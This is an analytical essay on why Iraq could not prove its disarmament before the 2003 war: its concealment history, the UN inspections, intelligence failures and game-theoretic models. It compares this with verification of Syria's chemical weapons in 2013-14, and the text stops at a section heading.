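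In early August Kamel fled to Jordan. He had supervised Saddam's security services as well as the weapons programmes, and by 1990 he was very likely the second most powerful man in Iraq, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of the Iraq Survey Group's report on Saddam's aims. He may have left mainly because of a feud with Saddam's son Uday. Nobody in Baghdad was sure what he would reveal. On 14 August Husam Amin, who headed the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors, listed the weapons programmes Kamel knew about and noted which ones Iraq had declared. Iraq then admitted them all, Pauly reports. It had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, and after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb within six months.

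Officials also gathered documents that they had kept from inspectors since the early 1990s. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's work on centrifuges for enriching uranium, described how they packed microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and photographs into boxes, drove them to Kamel's chicken farm and locked them in a henhouse. On 18 August a security officer hinted to inspectors that they should look there. The documents were genuine, and UNSCOM learned a great deal about the programmes from them, though the set was incomplete. But Iraq had staged the discovery to blame Kamel for hiding them. The CIA concluded in 2004 that the handover had been "a genuine attempt to come clean" while saving face, and that Iraq's major concealment operations ended in 1995. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, supposedly with the promise of a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him.

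Iraq lost credibility as it became more honest. The CIA found that the new disclosures had surprised the UN and strengthened the Western view of Iraq as "a successful and efficient deceiver". The conclusion was wrong, but an invented example shows why it was reasonable. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is skilled at concealment. They give a skilled state a 50 per cent chance of still hiding something and an unskilled one a 10 per cent chance, which makes 18 per cent overall. The state then reveals a large programme that it had concealed for four years, and the inspectors raise the chance that it is skilled to 80 per cent. Because a skilled state would now have less left to hide, they lower the chance that such a state is still hiding something from 50 per cent to 40. The overall chance is now 0.8 × 0.4 plus 0.2 × 0.1, or 34 per cent, nearly double what it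 was before the confession.

### Protecting Saddam

After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden so much. In the early 1990s Iraq had used the Special Security Organisation, the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard to conceal equipment and documents. From 1996, inspectors studied these units and asked more often to see military sites and presidential palaces. The same units protected Saddam, so Iraq had reasons to refuse that were unrelated to weapons.

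Gregory Koblentz, cited in War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, argues that this was why Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s. His evidence includes captured Iraqi records and interviews with former inspectors. In a 2004 Taipei Times opinion piece, an Iraqi officer similarly said that after 1995 Iraq blocked inspectors only when it saw a direct threat to the president. The officer also claimed to have intercepted conversations in which Duelfer, then UNSCOM's deputy head, discussed removing Saddam with senior US officials. The piece confirms that such discussions often took place.

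One officer's word is weak evidence, and the piece attacked Duelfer's report. But Saddam's suspicion of the inspectors had some basis. In January 1999 the New York Times and the Washington Post reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence in Iraq.

Iraqi officials also refused to implicate the security services in any declaration, so they could not explain convincingly how the weapons had disappeared. The services had carried out much of the destruction in 1991, and according to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners. In private, officials talked about the Nuremberg trials. Their fear of confessing was hard to separate from their wish to protect the regime.

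The explanation works best for the years that Koblentz applies it to. Pauly finds support for it in the later 1990s, especially after 1998, when the US Congress made Saddam's overthrow official policy. It cannot explain most of the lies of 1991 to 1995, when Iraq was hiding whole weapons programmes, banned equipment and documents. It also does not explain why Iraq became more open in 2002, unless Saddam had decided by then that an invasion threatened him more than the inspectors did.

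### Keeping Iran guessing

The Iraq Survey Group thought Saddam had been bluffing. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran from overrunning his army in the 1980s, and he still regarded Iran as Iraq's main enemy. He needed to disarm to end the sanctions, but he feared letting Iran see that he had. He compared inspections to a blow on the wrist, which can disable a strong arm. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid told interrogators that Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak and did not reveal that he was deceiving the world. RFE/RL reported that, according to Duelfer's testimony, many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons.

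Such a bluff can be rational. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models it as a game between a weak state and a strong one. The weak state decides whether to fund a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The strong state decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who always attacks; or an opportunist, who attacks only if the weak state seems unarmed. The weak state does not know which kind it faces.

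If inspections reveal everything, an opportunistic strong state will attack a weak state that is unarmed, so the weak state always tries to arm. If the weak state refuses inspections, the strong state cannot tell whether it is armed and may not attack. The weak state then has less reason to build weapons, because it gets some protection without paying for them. When weapons are expensive enough, even the strong state is better off not knowing whether the weak state is armed.

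If armed states showed their weapons, every silent state would be exposed as unarmed. Armed states stay silent too in the model because there is a small chance that the weak state's leader is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists. A leader who reveals weapons may look like that type and provoke an attack. Secrecy is also risky, because a strong state may attack an armed opponent that it would have left alone if it had known about the weapons.

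Iraq's position was harder than the weak state's in this model because Iraq had two opponents rather than one. Iran might have attacked if Iraq looked weak, and the United States might have attacked if Iraq seemed to be arming. A later paper, *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, finds that ambiguity can still be the best choice against two opponents, depending on how hawkish they are and how accurate their intelligence is.

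Neither model shows that Saddam was bluffing. The best evidence for a bluff is an episode that Baliga and Sjöström take from a 2006 article by Kevin Woods and colleagues. Saddam had told his inner circle that Iraq had no banned weapons, but he "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack.

But a good deal of evidence suggests that Iraq was not bluffing. It constantly said in public that it had destroyed its weapons, which would have undermined a bluff. The Survey Group itself reported that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, and that no Iraqi decision-maker had called Iran an imminent threat between 1991 and 2003. Pauly looked for signs of a bluff in the captured records and found "no new evidence" of one.

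The interrogations are also weaker evidence than they look. The Survey Group warned that prisoners who expected to be tried blamed dead or missing people and repeated what their questioners already knew. According to Braut-Hegghammer, UN inspectors had suggested the Iran explanation to Washington and London as early as 1992, so some of the investigators probably had it in mind before they asked. The FBI held 20 interviews and five conversations with Saddam in 2004, according to the National Security Archive (2012). He agreed that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When asked whether it had also been a mistake not to disclose everything, he said that was a very good question but did not answer it.

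Saddam probably did not mind if Iran was unsure. There is much less evidence that he obstructed inspectors in order to keep it unsure.

The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, which would have given him a reason to hide equipment and knowledge even if he had no weapons. It found no written plan, but his lieutenants inferred the goal from years of working with him and from occasional remarks. His secretary recalled that in 1991 Saddam told scientists to "preserve plans in their minds". Jafar Dhia Jafar, his former science adviser, believed Saddam would restart the programmes but had never heard him say so explicitly. Jafar thought keeping the scientists in the country was the only preparation Iraq had made.

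Saddam also seems to have held his officials to the ban while it lasted. Aziz said Saddam repeatedly told ministers to stay away from banned work. A former employee of the military industries had to sign a statement in 1993 accepting the death penalty if he broke the UN restrictions. Braut-Hegghammer found records showing that, after the inspectors left in 1998, scientists proposed new weapons programmes and officials turned them down because the work would violate UN resolutions.

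### The last months before the war

In early 2002 Iraqi officials considered answering American and British accusations by publishing Iraq's old weapons declarations in newspapers. In the internal letters that Braut-Hegghammer read, officials raised many objections: publication would spread weapons knowledge in breach of Iraq's treaty obligations, expose former suppliers and reveal details of Iraq's missiles. None of them warned that it would reveal a current programme. That December, officials cut some previously declared historical facts from Iraq's new declaration, in case someone used them to justify an invasion. Critics then accused Iraq of not being fully open.

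Saddam's government also had trouble getting its own staff to cooperate. It ordered them to let inspectors in even without Iraqi escorts, and senior officials spent hours persuading people that the order was genuine. Some staff hid documents in their gardens, either to sell later or because they expected the regime to fall. Some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said there were no weapons, and he kept asking whether any programme was still active. Officials also told staff not to mention nerve gas in any communication. They meant to prevent misunderstandings, but outsiders took the instruction as a sign that Iraq was removing evidence.

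Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. Disobedience explains why Iraq's cooperation looked half-hearted even when its leaders wanted it to succeed, but not why earlier cooperation had brought so little relief from sanctions.

By 2003 inspectors could get into buildings much more easily than they could interview people alone. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Inspectors asked for 54 private interviews with scientists and held 14. Iraq supplied 31 lists of scientists, five of which named experts who had handled or destroyed banned materials. Some of these experts had helped destroy the anthrax, but the inspectors left Iraq before they could interview them.

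These figures do not show who prevented the other 40 interviews. Scientists might have feared punishment for saying the wrong thing, whatever the official orders were. Blix remembered an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort in those months to find evidence and provide people to interview. Yet in February the minister in charge of military industry told a security meeting that the Americans wanted to use "our honorable scientists as tools for their hostile intentions".

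Many Iraqi officials no longer believed that their answers would make any difference. At a dinner in Baghdad that month, Amin told Blix the war would happen whatever either of them did. Steve Coll's history *The Achilles Trap* (2024), which Pauly quotes, similarly calls American diplomacy before the invasion "a test designed for Saddam to fail". After the war, a former US inspector questioned captured Iraqi scientists to try to resolve the old gaps in the material balance. They were surprised, because they had assumed the questions were only a pretext.

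## How did missing proof become an argument for war?

By early 2003 UN inspectors could not account for thousands of Iraqi bombs and large amounts of chemical and biological agent. The American and British governments argued that Iraq still had them. But on 27 January Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that the UN's 1999 lists of open questions "do not contend that weapons of mass destruction remain in Iraq", though they did not rule it out either (Squassoni 2003, *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress).

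### The last chance to declare

The Council adopted *Resolution 1441 (2002)* unanimously on 8 November 2002. The resolution gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes. It found Iraq already in "material breach" of its obligations, a violation serious enough to put the 1991 ceasefire in question, and recalled the Council's earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

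Iraq would commit a further breach if its declaration contained false statements or omissions and it failed to cooperate fully. According to Squassoni, some people thought an omission alone would be enough, while others also wanted evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. The Council would again make the decision.

Iraq had carried the burden of proof since 1991. The main penalty for failing to meet it had been continued sanctions, but now it was probably invasion. Squassoni pointed out that some people might want stronger evidence of a violation if the response was to be war, but the Bush administration insisted that the burden stay on Iraq.

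On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages. According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*, it was supposed to cover any banned activity since the inspectors had left and answer the questions still open from before. Iraq maintained that it had no banned weapons and mostly repeated old declarations, though it added a good deal about missiles and biotechnology since 1998, which Blix welcomed. On 19 December the inspectors told the Council that the declaration contained little new information.

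Iraq would have declared that it had no anthrax whether or not it was hiding any. Admitting to a stockpile would have provided new information, but Iraq had none to admit to. Only supporting evidence could have distinguished a true denial from a false one, and Iraq had little to offer because it had carried out the destruction of 1991 in secret.

On the day of the inspectors' verdict, the US State Department published its own list of omissions. Some were real gaps, such as the missing growth media for bacteria. But the department also complained that Iraq had not accounted for its efforts to buy uranium from Niger. In March 2003 the IAEA found that the documents behind this allegation were not authentic, so the department had faulted Iraq for omitting something that, as far as anyone could show, had never happened.

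Other omissions were genuine. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, said that Iraq had declared 231 illegally imported missile engines when it had imported 380. In February inspectors found undeclared drones at an airfield in Samarra, though it was unclear whether they were connected to chemical or biological weapons. These omissions gave governments good reason to doubt the rest of the declaration, but they were not evidence of a stockpile.

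### Blix, Powell and the first reports

In his report of 27 January, Blix distinguished cooperation on process, such as access to buildings, from cooperation on substance, such as handing over weapons, documents and the names of staff. He said Iraq had done "rather well" on process. According to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003), inspectors had entered every site they wanted to see, promptly in all cases but one.

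Blix was much harsher on substance. PBS (2003) quoted him as saying that Iraq "appears not to have come to a genuine acceptance, not even today", of disarmament. He cited some 6,500 chemical bombs that were unaccounted for and anthrax that "might still exist". Inspectors had found some empty chemical warheads that month, and he said these "could be the tip of a submerged iceberg".

Substance was the hardest thing for an Iraq without weapons to provide. It could have offered more documents and let witnesses speak more freely, and Blix was right to ask for both, but it could not hand over bombs it had melted down in 1991. Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed al-Douri, replied that his country was opening all its doors and hiding no reports, according to the Acronym Institute's *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council*. His reply answered Blix's questions about process but not the ones about substance.

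Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as head of the IAEA, reported the same day that inspectors had found no banned nuclear activity. He thought they could give credible assurances within a few months. The White House spokesman said Blix's report clearly showed that Iraq was not complying. Most of the press also took the two reports as evidence that Iraq was not complying.

On 5 February Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented American intelligence to the Council. He played recordings of Iraqi officers discussing how to hide modified vehicles and ordering colleagues not to mention "nerve agents" over the radio. He showed satellite photographs of trucks and equipment leaving what he described as chemical weapons bunkers at Taji before an inspection. He also cited four sources who described about 18 mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and said inspectors could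 hardly hope to find them without Iraq's help.

Much of this was evidence of concealment, and Powell inferred from it that there were weapons to conceal. But an army that was merely afraid of being misunderstood could also have given the radio order, for instance. On 14 February Blix raised a similar doubt about the photographs. They were taken several weeks apart, so the movement at the site could "just as easily have been a routine activity" as preparation for an inspection.

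Blix also told the Council that American intelligence had sometimes been useful. In January, a tip had led inspectors to a scientist's home, where they found more than 2,000 pages on enriching uranium with lasers, but other tips had led them to sites with nothing banned. He thought Iraq was starting to take cooperation more seriously, but he did not call this a breakthrough. His missile experts had concluded that the Al Samoud 2 exceeded the range limit, so Iraq would have to destroy it.

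### The reports of 7 March

Iraq had first argued that the missile was legal. By Blix's next report, on 7 March, Iraq had destroyed 34 of the missiles under UN supervision, including four training missiles, along with two warheads, a launcher and five engines. Blix said, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," and called this the first substantial disarmament since the mid-1990s. The speeches are in the Acronym Institute's *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*.

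Dominique de Villepin, the French foreign minister, thought Iraq's destruction of missiles showed that inspections worked. Powell replied that nobody knew how many missiles Iraq had, or whether it could make more. Straw called the destruction a calculated concession on just one of 29 groups of open questions. Their objection was partly reasonable, because destroying declared missiles gives little evidence of whether Iraq had undeclared weapons. But the same objection would apply to anything Iraq chose to hand over.

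Blix said Iraq had offered much more help since the end of January, probably because of outside pressure. He could not call this the "immediate" cooperation that resolution 1441 required, because it had come three or four months late. Inspectors had looked for the mobile laboratories and found food-testing vehicles and containers of seed-processing equipment. They used ground-penetrating radar at several places and found no underground weapons plants. Blix estimated that the main remaining disarmament tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq cooperated fully.

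Blix himself sometimes inferred too much from missing evidence. He argued that because Iraq could name so many people who took part in the 1991 destruction, "surely there must also remain records" of how much they had destroyed. This was a sensible guess about a bureaucratic state, and Iraq did still have some papers, but people can remember who was at a burning pit even if no one recorded the quantities.

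ElBaradei could be much firmer about the nuclear programme. His inspectors had visited 141 sites, taken air samples every week and driven some 2,000 kilometres in three weeks with radiation detectors. They had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

The most disputed item was a type of aluminium tube that Iraq had tried to buy. American officials thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were for rockets. The Americans were suspicious partly because Iraq wanted the tubes made so precisely. Iraq supplied designs, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and the IAEA worked out where the specifications had come from. Engineers had taken the original measurements from a few imported rockets before 1987. The project kept stalling, and successive committees changed the figures. The IAEA concluded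 that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. Powell answered that a European country had new information, and that its experts thought the specifications were too exact for ordinary rockets.

Inspectors could make progress on the tubes because the accusation concerned particular objects with a possible innocent use, and Iraq still had the paperwork to show that use. The accusation about Niger was also specific, so the IAEA could compare the alleged contract papers with real letters from Niger's government. Nobody could check in the same way whether anthrax was hidden somewhere in Iraq.

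Powell also distrusted ElBaradei's conclusion because of the IAEA's record. In 1991, he said, the agency had been days away from finding that Iraq had no nuclear programme, and it had been badly wrong. But by 2003 the agency had spent years learning about that programme and had much wider rights of inspection, so its earlier mistake was a reason to check its work, not to expect the same error again.

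### How finding nothing counted against Iraq

In March 2002, when Iraq was still refusing inspections, the US national security adviser Condoleezza Rice said that Saddam "obviously" had something to hide. After the inspectors returned, Straw told the Council that the restrictions on interviews were "the most incriminating evidence" that Iraq was hiding something. Both inferences were reasonable up to a point, since a state with hidden weapons is more likely to obstruct inspectors than one without them. But by the same logic, cooperation should count at least a little in a state's favour.

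Squassoni described how people who thought inspections could never provide assurance interpreted the results. To them, obstruction suggested or even proved that Iraq was hiding weapons, while cooperation proved very little. If inspectors found nothing, they took that only as a sign of the limits of inspections. People who reason this way cannot learn from inspections that a state has disarmed, because they have decided in advance to discount any result that would suggest it.

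Powell's speech of 7 March had a similar flaw. If Iraq really wanted to disarm, he said, inspectors would not need to look for mobile laboratories, because Iraq would present them. He said the same of underground facilities "that we know exist". Iraq could pass this test only if it had the laboratories. Powell also argued that a cooperative Iraq would have produced thousands of pages of answers in place of UNMOVIC's 167 pages of questions. Straw said the Iraqis already had "the answer book". Both men assumed that a government always knows what became of its weapons, but Iraq had lost track of some of its own.

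There was strong evidence that Iraq had been dishonest. Powell counted 17 cases in UNMOVIC's document where earlier inspectors had found evidence against Iraq's claims, and he read out the history of the R-400 bombs, for which Iraq had kept changing its figures. With that record, Iraq could not expect anyone to take its word. But Powell went further and said the document "conclusively" showed that Iraq could still make chemical and biological weapons. Even if that was right, it did not show that Iraq had any.

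An inspection that finds nothing is also evidence, and its strength depends on where the inspectors looked. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons and gives inspectors her ten best tips. If the weapons exist, each tip independently has a one-in-five chance of leading to some, so the chance that all ten fail is about 11 per cent (0.8 to the power of ten). If there are no weapons, all ten will fail. After ten failures, she should be only about 49 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons. But if each tip had a one-in-fifty chance, she should still be about 88 per cent sure.

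So an analyst could stay almost certain that Iraq had a stockpile only if she thought her own tips were nearly useless. American officials did not describe theirs that way. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told a Senate committee on 11 February that the United States had given inspectors every site it had "of high or moderate value". He also said they had little chance of finding weapons without Iraq's full cooperation. The better the list of sites was, the more the failure to find a stockpile should have made him doubt that one existed.

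### What the intelligence inquiries found

After the war, official inquiries in both countries examined how analysts had handled the lack of evidence. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed, reported in 2005 that American analysts had started by assuming that Iraq had banned weapons and had in effect demanded proof that it did not. They attributed gaps in the evidence to Iraqi deception, and some disregarded information that did not fit that assumption.

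Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence attributed part of the problem to analysts overcorrecting after they had underestimated Iraq's programmes before the 1991 war. Worst-case estimates then tended to lose their caveats and become the accepted view. Butler was also surprised that nobody had re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003, when inspections were finding so little.

By late February, good leads seemed to be running out. The Iraq Inquiry recorded that Britain was still suggesting sites to UNMOVIC but was "less confident about these than some of the previous targets". Yet the inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, found in its final report of 2016 that neither Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee nor its policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had banned weapons or programmes. They took Iraq's denials as more evidence of a strategy of denial.

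The main American assessment was also out of date. The intelligence agencies wrote it in October 2002, using only information gathered before the inspectors returned, according to the Arms Control Association's *Separating Fact from Bush Administration Fiction About Iraq's Suspected WMD (Again)*. The association argued that Blix and ElBaradei's findings gave ample reason to reassess it. Bush had signed Congress's authorisation to use force on 16 October, six weeks before the first inspection.

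Careful analysts might still not have concluded that Iraq was disarmed. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the intelligence failure, thought that "a responsible judgment could not have been that the [WMD] programs had ceased". He was probably right about 2002. Analysts could responsibly have said that Iraq probably had some weapons, that most of the evidence was old or indirect, and that new inspections might change their minds. They failed mainly by being too sure and by not revising their judgments.

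David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors proved to be a fatal mistake* goes further and calls three premises of the case for war untrue: that Iraq had banned weapons, that it was developing more, and that it was breaking its disarmament obligations. But the Al Samoud 2 missile alone makes the third at least partly right.

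### A war fought on suspicion

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) offered a theory of how the failure to verify Iraq's disarmament could have caused the war. In their theory, one state fears that a weaker one will secretly build a weapon that changes the balance of power between them. If the stronger state could see everything, it could deter the weaker one by threatening to attack as soon as work began. When it can't, it may attack without conclusive evidence.

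In a simple version of the argument, a weaker state chooses whether to build a weapon, and a stronger state chooses whether to attack without seeing that choice. Let c be the stronger state's loss from a war, and L the larger loss it would suffer if the other state became armed. If the chance that the weaker state is building is p, the stronger state loses pL on average by staying out, so it should attack when p is greater than c/L. If c is a tenth of L, any suspicion above 10 per cent is enough.

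The weaker state pays k to build the weapon and gains G if nobody attacks, so building is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is below 1 − k/G. Neither state can stick to one choice. If the weaker state always built, the stronger would always attack, and building would be pointless. If it never built, the stronger would never attack, and building would be safe. In the only equilibrium, the weaker state builds with probability c/L and the stronger attacks with probability 1 − k/G. When c/L is one tenth, nine out of ten attacks hit a state that was not building the weapon. Debs and Monteiro call such wars "mistaken" because the target was not arming, although attacking was rational at the time.

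In a blog summary of their theory, Debs and Monteiro argued that Washington invaded mainly to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders more afraid of an Iraqi bomb, partly because they imagined Iraq passing one to terrorists, and less confident that their intelligence agencies would detect a weapons program in time. They also expected few losses in a war with Iraq. North Korea was closer to having a bomb, but a war there risked far greater losses because it could have done enormous damage to American allies with ordinary artillery.

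The theory explains how a government could fight over a weapon that probably did not exist, but it fits the nuclear evidence less well. Inspectors had made the most progress on the nuclear programme, and by 7 March ElBaradei had dealt with the main accusations. The theory also depends on doubt, whereas many officials in Washington seem to have been sure that Iraq was arming. They may have been sure for bad reasons, but then the theory leaves out the most important part of the story, how they came to believe it.

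William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate in political science, replied that inspections can also make weapons more difficult and expensive to build, which the model left out. Inspectors cannot see everything, but they can watch the places where building a weapon would be easiest, so a state that still wants one has to work elsewhere. In the algebra above, this raises k, so building becomes less attractive and the stronger state has less reason to attack.

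Spaniel's main point was that inspections can make a peaceful bargain possible by raising the cost of arming. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If the weaker one armed, it could expect to get 60, and arming would cost it 5. It will give up the weapon for about 55, which leaves the stronger state with 45. If the stronger state could get 50 by fighting, it will fight. If inspections raise the cost of arming to 15, the weaker state will settle for about 45, the stronger keeps 55, and both prefer a deal to war. The weaker state's promise not to arm is believable because it would gain nothing by breaking it, even though nobody can see everything it does.

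Spaniel then argued that Iraq had reached this point by February 2003. With 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, Saddam could see that the threat was real, and he opened up to the inspectors. If uncertainty had been the problem, Washington should have started negotiating, but it ignored the change. He concluded that imperfect information did not cause the war.

Debs and Monteiro replied that Spaniel had not shown that Washington knew the truth. His main evidence for Iraq's new openness was a passage in Blix's memoirs, and Blix's reports at the time had been much more ambiguous. This criticism of the history is fair, but it does not answer Spaniel's question about why the Americans made no effort to find out more. Debs and Monteiro also argued that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no weapons programme, it might still have attacked for fear of failing to detect a future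 one.

That last argument makes the missing proof much less important. If American leaders mainly feared what Iraq might build later, a perfect account of every bomb from 1991 would not have reassured them, and they would have needed confidence in long-term monitoring. UN resolutions already provided for monitoring after disarmament, and Blix reminded the Council on 7 March that it was meant to "strike an alarm" if Iraq revived a programme. It is unclear whether the Council would have kept monitoring going for decades, given that the four years without inspectors had caused little public debate.

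### Had Washington already decided?

Many scholars think the Bush administration wanted the war for other reasons. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides the literature into two schools. The security school, which includes Debs and Monteiro, holds that Bush invaded mainly to protect the United States after the attacks of 2001. The hegemony school holds that he mainly wanted to preserve or extend American dominance, and that Iraq's supposed weapons were a pretext.

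Ahsan Butt, a member of the second school, thinks the United States wanted to show its strength after being attacked and chose Iraq because it was weak, isolated and unpopular. On this view, Iraq could have done nothing to avoid the war. Butt quotes Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, saying on 11 September that the United States needed to bomb something besides Afghanistan to prove that it was "big and strong". Others in the school think Bush wanted to spread democracy in the Middle East. Tenet wrote in his memoirs that senior officials showed little interest in the details of Iraq's weapons, and he doubted that the weapons were the main cause of the war.

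The historian Melvyn Leffler disagrees, arguing that Bush remained undecided until January 2003 and went to the UN against the advice of Rumsfeld and Vice President Dick Cheney, knowing that Saddam might stay in power if inspections succeeded. Leffler relies heavily on interviews with former officials, who have an interest in saying that they tried to avoid war. But even if the United States had wanted dominance for decades, as Butt's school argues, that desire alone cannot explain why it invaded in 2003 and not in 1998, when the inspectors left.

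More documents may not settle the dispute. In October 2001 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Bush that they needed to "deal with Saddam" and could work out a strategy later. Leffler reads Blair's letters as a loose timetable for pressuring Iraq, whereas Butt takes this one as a sign that the two men had already agreed on regime change.

Stieb does not choose between the schools, but he doubts that Bush's diplomacy was a real test. Most of Bush's advisers already thought that containing Iraq had failed, and Stieb argues that the administration set the standard for inspections so high that they were almost bound to fail. Consistent with this, the Iraq Inquiry records that in early 2003 James Cunningham, a senior American diplomat at the UN, did not object to publishing UNMOVIC's long document on all the open questions, provided that it came without the list of key remaining tasks.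 Iraq could have learned from the list which tasks it had to finish first. The Inquiry does not record his reasons, so this is only weak support for Stieb's argument.

The evidence best supports a modest version of the hegemony school's claim, that by early 2003 Washington was no longer willing to let inspections change its course, whatever its original motive. Stieb suggests that Washington's deep pessimism about Saddam may have amounted to a decision for war even before Bush formally made one. The evidence that Bush had irrevocably decided on war by the end of 2001 is weaker, because he could have wanted to remove Saddam without having settled on an invasion.

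Missing proof was therefore probably not enough to cause the war, and better proof might not have prevented it. But the lack of proof could still have mattered to governments that wanted war for other reasons, because they had to persuade others. Patrick Porter, a historian of Britain's part in the war, argues that Blair's government never seriously considered alternatives and worried mainly about how to make a military campaign look legitimate and win enough support for it. Both would have been much harder if Iraq could have shown what had happened to its weapons.

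## What did inspectors verify in Syria in 2013 and 2014?

In 2013, ten years after invading Iraq, the United States came close to attacking Syria over chemical weapons. Unlike Iraq in 2003, Syria had the weapons, and it gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under threat of a strike. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of what Syria had declared, but they did not confirm that the declaration was complete.

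### The attack on Ghouta

UN inspectors arrived in Damascus on 18 August 2013 to investigate reports of chemical attacks. Early in the morning on 21 August, rockets struck the suburbs known as Ghouta, and the Secretary-General told the inspectors to go there first. The government and the rebels observed a ceasefire for five hours a day while they worked. The inspectors spent only seven and a half hours in the affected areas, and a sniper shot at their convoy on the first visit.

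The inspectors still took 30 samples from the impact sites and nearby, interviewed more than 50 survivors and medical staff, and tested 34 people who had symptoms of poisoning. Most of the environmental samples contained sarin or related chemicals, and the medical tests showed that almost all of the patients had been exposed to sarin. In their report, published on 16 September (United Nations, 2013), the inspectors cited "clear and convincing evidence" that the rockets had contained sarin. Their job was to find out whether someone had used chemical weapons, so they did not say who had fired the rockets. The United States blamed the Syrian government.

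Nobody knows exactly how many people died. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* reports more than 1,000 deaths, including hundreds of children, while Kimball's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (2026) reports more than 1,400.

### Disarmament under threat

President Barack Obama had planned to respond with missile strikes, but in late August he decided to ask Congress first. Susan Rice, his national security adviser, recalled in her memoir that the decision left her "stunned". Congress was unenthusiastic, and while it deliberated, American and Russian diplomats negotiated the framework of 14 September.

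Obama said the plan had "emerged only with a credible threat of U.S. military action", according to Common Dreams (2013), and he kept American forces in the region in case diplomacy failed. Syria's change of position supports his claim. It had told a Security Council committee that it had no chemical weapons, then admitted to a programme that went back more than forty years, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024) recounts. But to avoid the strikes, Syria only had to declare enough to satisfy Washington, and that might have been less than its whole programme.

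In the agreement reproduced in OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), the United States and Russia said, without giving the figures, that they had reached a "shared assessment" of the number and types of chemical weapons Syria had. They could compare Syria's declaration with this estimate. But Russia was Syria's ally, so Syria may also have learned roughly how much the Americans expected it to declare.

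The two governments decided to take as much of the chemical stockpile as possible out of Syria and destroy it abroad. States usually destroy chemical weapons in specially built plants on their own territory, but that takes years, and nobody wanted to build such a plant during a civil war.

### Moving the stockpile

The OPCW and the UN set up a joint mission in October 2013. By the end of that month inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites Syria had declared. Fighting kept them away from the other two, but Syria said it had abandoned both and moved their equipment to sites the inspectors could reach.

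The stockpile included mustard gas and the raw materials for sarin. Syria had to bring the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected them. Syria fell well behind schedule. After a shipment on 24 April 2014, two months passed before the last 100 tonnes or so left on the Danish ship Ark Futura on 23 June. Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, pointed out that this was nearly six months late, the Arms Control Association reported. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, acknowledged delays but called Syria's cooperation "satisfactory", according to The Moscow Times (2014).

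The most dangerous chemicals went to the Cape Ray, an American ship equipped to break them down by reacting them with water (hydrolysis). Nobody had destroyed chemical weapons at sea before, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *The Cape Ray Signals Mission Complete* (2014). The crew had finished by 18 August, several weeks early. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States disposed of other chemicals and the ship's waste. The OPCW's fund for destroying Syria's chemical weapons received more than €48 million in 2013 and 2014.

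Syria itself destroyed its declared munitions and its equipment for making chemical agents and filling weapons. Twelve production facilities were still standing in June, and Syria wanted to convert them to other uses. In July it agreed to demolish seven hangars and permanently seal five underground structures, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syrian Chemicals Destroyed on U.S. Ship*. Inspectors eventually verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

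This was a considerable achievement, and the inspectors could vouch for it because the chemicals were in front of them. But they had only the government's word for the weapons that Syria said it had used up or destroyed before it joined the Convention, just as earlier inspectors had only Iraq's word for the weapons it had destroyed in secret. In October 2024 the OPCW was still worried about "large quantities" of these Syrian agents and munitions, whose fate it could not fully verify.

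### What officials said in public

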